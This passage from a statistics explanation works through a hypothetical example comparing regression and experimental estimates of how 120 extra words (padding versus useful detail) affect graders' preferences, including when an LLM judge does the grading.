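Suppose the sample has 200 responses and five graders compare each pair of versions. If graders' errors have the same correlation as in the clustering example, the 1,000 labels for each comparison are equivalent to 500 independent ones. The results might look like this, in percentage points with standard errors in brackets.

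| Estimate | Effect of 120 extra words |
|---|---|
| Regression | 8.0 (1.7) |
| Experiment, padding | 2.0 (2.2) |
| Experiment, useful detail | 12.0 (2.2) |
| Gap between regression and padding | 6.0 (2.8) |

The regression estimate lies between the two experimental ones, as we would expect if only some of the extra words in ordinary responses are useful. The interval for the gap barely excludes zero, so a smaller experiment would not have been enough to detect it. With an LLM judge, labels are cheap, so the analyst could use all the responses and show the judge each pair in both orders.

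The gap depends on more than the value of content. Padding may also make a response less similar to the prompt. If it lowers the similarity score by 0.05, the regression predicts a 2.5-point loss from lower similarity, so the net predicted gain is 5.5 points instead of 8 and the gap is 3.5 points. The regression also averages over length differences of many sizes, while the experiment tests only a 120-word difference. If the effect of length levels off, the two estimates could differ even if the extra words were equally useful in both.

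Padding can also win more often than the regression predicts, for instance if graders penalised mistakes in the longer original responses.
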